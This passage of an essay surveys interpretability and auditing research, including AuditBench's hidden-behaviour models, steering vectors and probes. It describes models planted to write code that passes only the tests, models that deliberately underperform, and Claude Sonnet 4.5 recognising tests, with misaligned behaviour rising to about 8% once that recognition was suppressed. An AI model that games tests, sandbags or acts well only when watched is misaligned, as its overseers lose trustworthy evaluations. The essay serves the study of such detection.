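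The three best tools use only the model's outputs. Dictionaries helped little overall, but they made a difference in one case. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one of these models, the investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a dictionary. The dictionary's features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. With each of two of the output-based tools, the investigator found the scepticism in 15 of 16 runs.

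In another case, the hidden behaviour was to write code that gives the right answers only for the tests in a problem. The dictionary listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a direct clue. The investigator didn't work out how to use this part of the explanation. It asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour.

Outputs aren't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which auditors with access only to outputs failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The results in *AuditBench* also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On the hardest group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

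Allowing ten guesses is lenient, because someone deciding whether to release a model would need to know which guess to believe. Every model in the collection also had something to find, so the test can't show whether an investigator would recognise a model with nothing to find.

### Explaining an ordinary mistake

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI investigator look for unexpected behaviour in models' replies, mostly to prompts from real users, and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator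 renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

That is enough for a programmer who wants to avoid the mistake. The investigator found it without looking inside the model, and a complete investigation costs one or two dollars.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether looking inside the model would have helped. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Opus did no better when it could also consult a dictionary, an activation oracle or written descriptions of the model's activity.

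They suggest that planted behaviours are easier to detect because these tools reveal concepts that have no obvious place in the conversation. Ordinary mistakes usually come from something in the prompt. The tools tend to show both the cause and the mistake, but not the causal link between them. The written descriptions stated that link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An attribution graph is designed to show such links, but the experiment did not include one.

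People can also fix a mistake without fully explaining it. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026), a small language model browsed live websites and had to choose each action from a list. It invented an action that wasn't on the list in 32.6% of cases, such as typing in a search box that the page didn't have. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activity, to predict these invented actions before the model wrote anything. Given an invented action and a valid one, the probe would rate the invented action as riskier about 80% of the time.

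Pushing the activity along a direction taken from the probe corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, bad actions would fall from 326 to about 96 per 1,000, so a company might reasonably use the fix. But Aghzal and colleagues call their explanation partial. They established that the list of actions influenced the model's choice, but not which property of the list led it to invent one. The fix also lost much of its effect when they slightly changed how the prompt presented the actions. The company would know enough to install the fix but couldn't predict whether it would still work after the next change to the prompt.

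### Judging research by its use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted something close to the narrow view as a research policy. In late 2025, its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead choose *proxy tasks*, concrete tasks with measurable results that stand in for a larger goal, and try the simplest methods first. Neel Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

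The team's experience with dictionaries was one reason. In 2024 it worked on reducing reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a lower error would let anyone do. It learned more from concrete tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built from features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Dictionaries were good, however, at revealing things nobody was looking for.

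The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this recognition, known as a *steering vector*. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind points out that the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and that dictionaries did no better than the steering vector.

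That was enough to show that the original 0% was misleading. It doesn't establish that the true rate is 8%, because the steering only partly solved the problem and could have had side effects. Google DeepMind says that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a similar standard for the whole field. They call research actionable if it leads people to make decisions, outside interpretability, that they would not have made otherwise. They judge it by how precisely it specifies an action and how well the evidence shows that the action helps. A paper whose only practical claim is that its findings "could inform safety research" does badly on both counts. They also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives such as changing the prompt.

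Orgad and colleagues also ask researchers to specify who can act on their findings. A radiologist, for example, needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and she can't learn that from the fact that two layers of the network interact.

Usefulness is a sensible standard for deciding what to fund, but it doesn't measure understanding. The probe's direction helped the browsing model even though nobody knew exactly why the model invented actions. A person can also understand a mechanism that she has no reason to change. In addition, a proxy task can be a poor guide to the larger goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

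Another objection is that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will be useful. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Orgad and colleagues discuss a similar argument by David Bau and agree that not all research has to be useful immediately. Google DeepMind also allows open-ended exploration, but aims to see promising signs within two weeks.

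### Studying the network from above

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the detailed approach will ever produce useful results. They are responding to an essay by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hopes that people will understand the inner workings of AI before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a neural network is a complex system, with a huge number of parts and countless weak interactions. They argue that researchers should start from its large-scale patterns, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without following individual molecules. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite DeepMind's attempt to trace how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. The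 work took months, and the parts it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

They prefer *representation engineering*, which involves finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthening or weakening them. The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 worked similarly.

The comparison with weather is helpful but limited. Forecasters can trust their large-scale models because they check the predictions against the weather every day. Developers have no such record for situations a neural network has never faced. The argument about rare cases also counts against representation engineering, since a single direction for honesty leaves out even more detail than an attribution graph.

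In *AuditBench*, steering models towards honesty made the investigator much less successful, partly because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. But another kind of steering, based on prompts that drew out confessions, was among the best tools that used the models' internal activity.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues, in response to critics, that the field has already produced improvements, including better designs for some language models. These are successes if the standard is usefulness, but a better design doesn't mean that anyone can explain why a particular model gave a particular answer.

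### The behaviour that nobody flagged

The narrow view assumes that someone already knows what to ask. Suppose a company's tests flag ten worrying behaviours in a model. A reader explains all ten correctly and accurately predicts the effect of every edit she proposes, but the model also has an eleventh that no test has triggered.

Her success is good evidence that she could explain the eleventh behaviour if someone showed it to her, provided it is similar to the others. It is not evidence about whether the behaviour exists, because the ten are the behaviours the tests could detect, not a random sample of what the model does.

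Whether her explanations help depends on whether the behaviours have a common cause. If all ten come from a hidden aim to exploit the scoring of answers, and she has found that aim, she can work out where else it might affect behaviour. But many behaviours have unrelated causes. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model replaced a user's data with a sine wave, apparently because it plots sine waves by default in the programming language MATLAB. In another, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". Someone who could explain the first behaviour would have no reason to expect the second.

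A list of known problems can make a search worse. In *AuditBench*, Petri's preset scenarios were mostly about high-stakes sabotage. When the investigator read Petri's reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up on possible problems Petri had flagged. It found models that agree with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the reports, but its successes at finding models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37.

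A defender of the narrow view could treat "What have we missed?" as one more question to answer, and use two independent searches to estimate roughly how many behaviours remain unfound. If one search finds ten behaviours and the other finds eight, including four of the first ten, the second search seems to catch about 40% of what is there. Its eight behaviours would then be 40% of a total of 20. The two searches together have found 14, so about six would remain. This method requires no knowledge of the mechanism, but the estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same behaviours, and it doesn't identify the missing ones.

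Dictionaries might help to find them, since a dictionary can reveal things that nobody was looking for. Karvonen and colleagues are sceptical of a similar claim about written descriptions of a model's activity. In four published cases where such descriptions had suggested the cause of a behaviour, they found that Opus could guess the cause from an account of the behaviour alone. But someone had already noticed the behaviour in all four cases. There is no account of the eleventh behaviour to guess from, so tools that look inside the model could still have an advantage.

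Others want to understand the whole network. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, whose author works on sparse circuits, argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what a model is doing. Someone with a reasonably complete account of how a model makes decisions might see, before any test has caught it misbehaving, that it behaves well only when it expects to be watched.

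This is the best reason to want more than a collection of separate explanations. But nobody has such an account of a large model, and there may not be one short enough for a person to grasp. A general account could also make the reader less alert to exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who warns that trying to explain things leads learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook cases that don't fit.

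The reader therefore understands enough to advise the company on any of the ten behaviours. Whether the model is safe to release also depends on the eleventh behaviour, which she has no basis for judging. The company would have to rely on further searches, limits on what the model can do, and monitoring after release.
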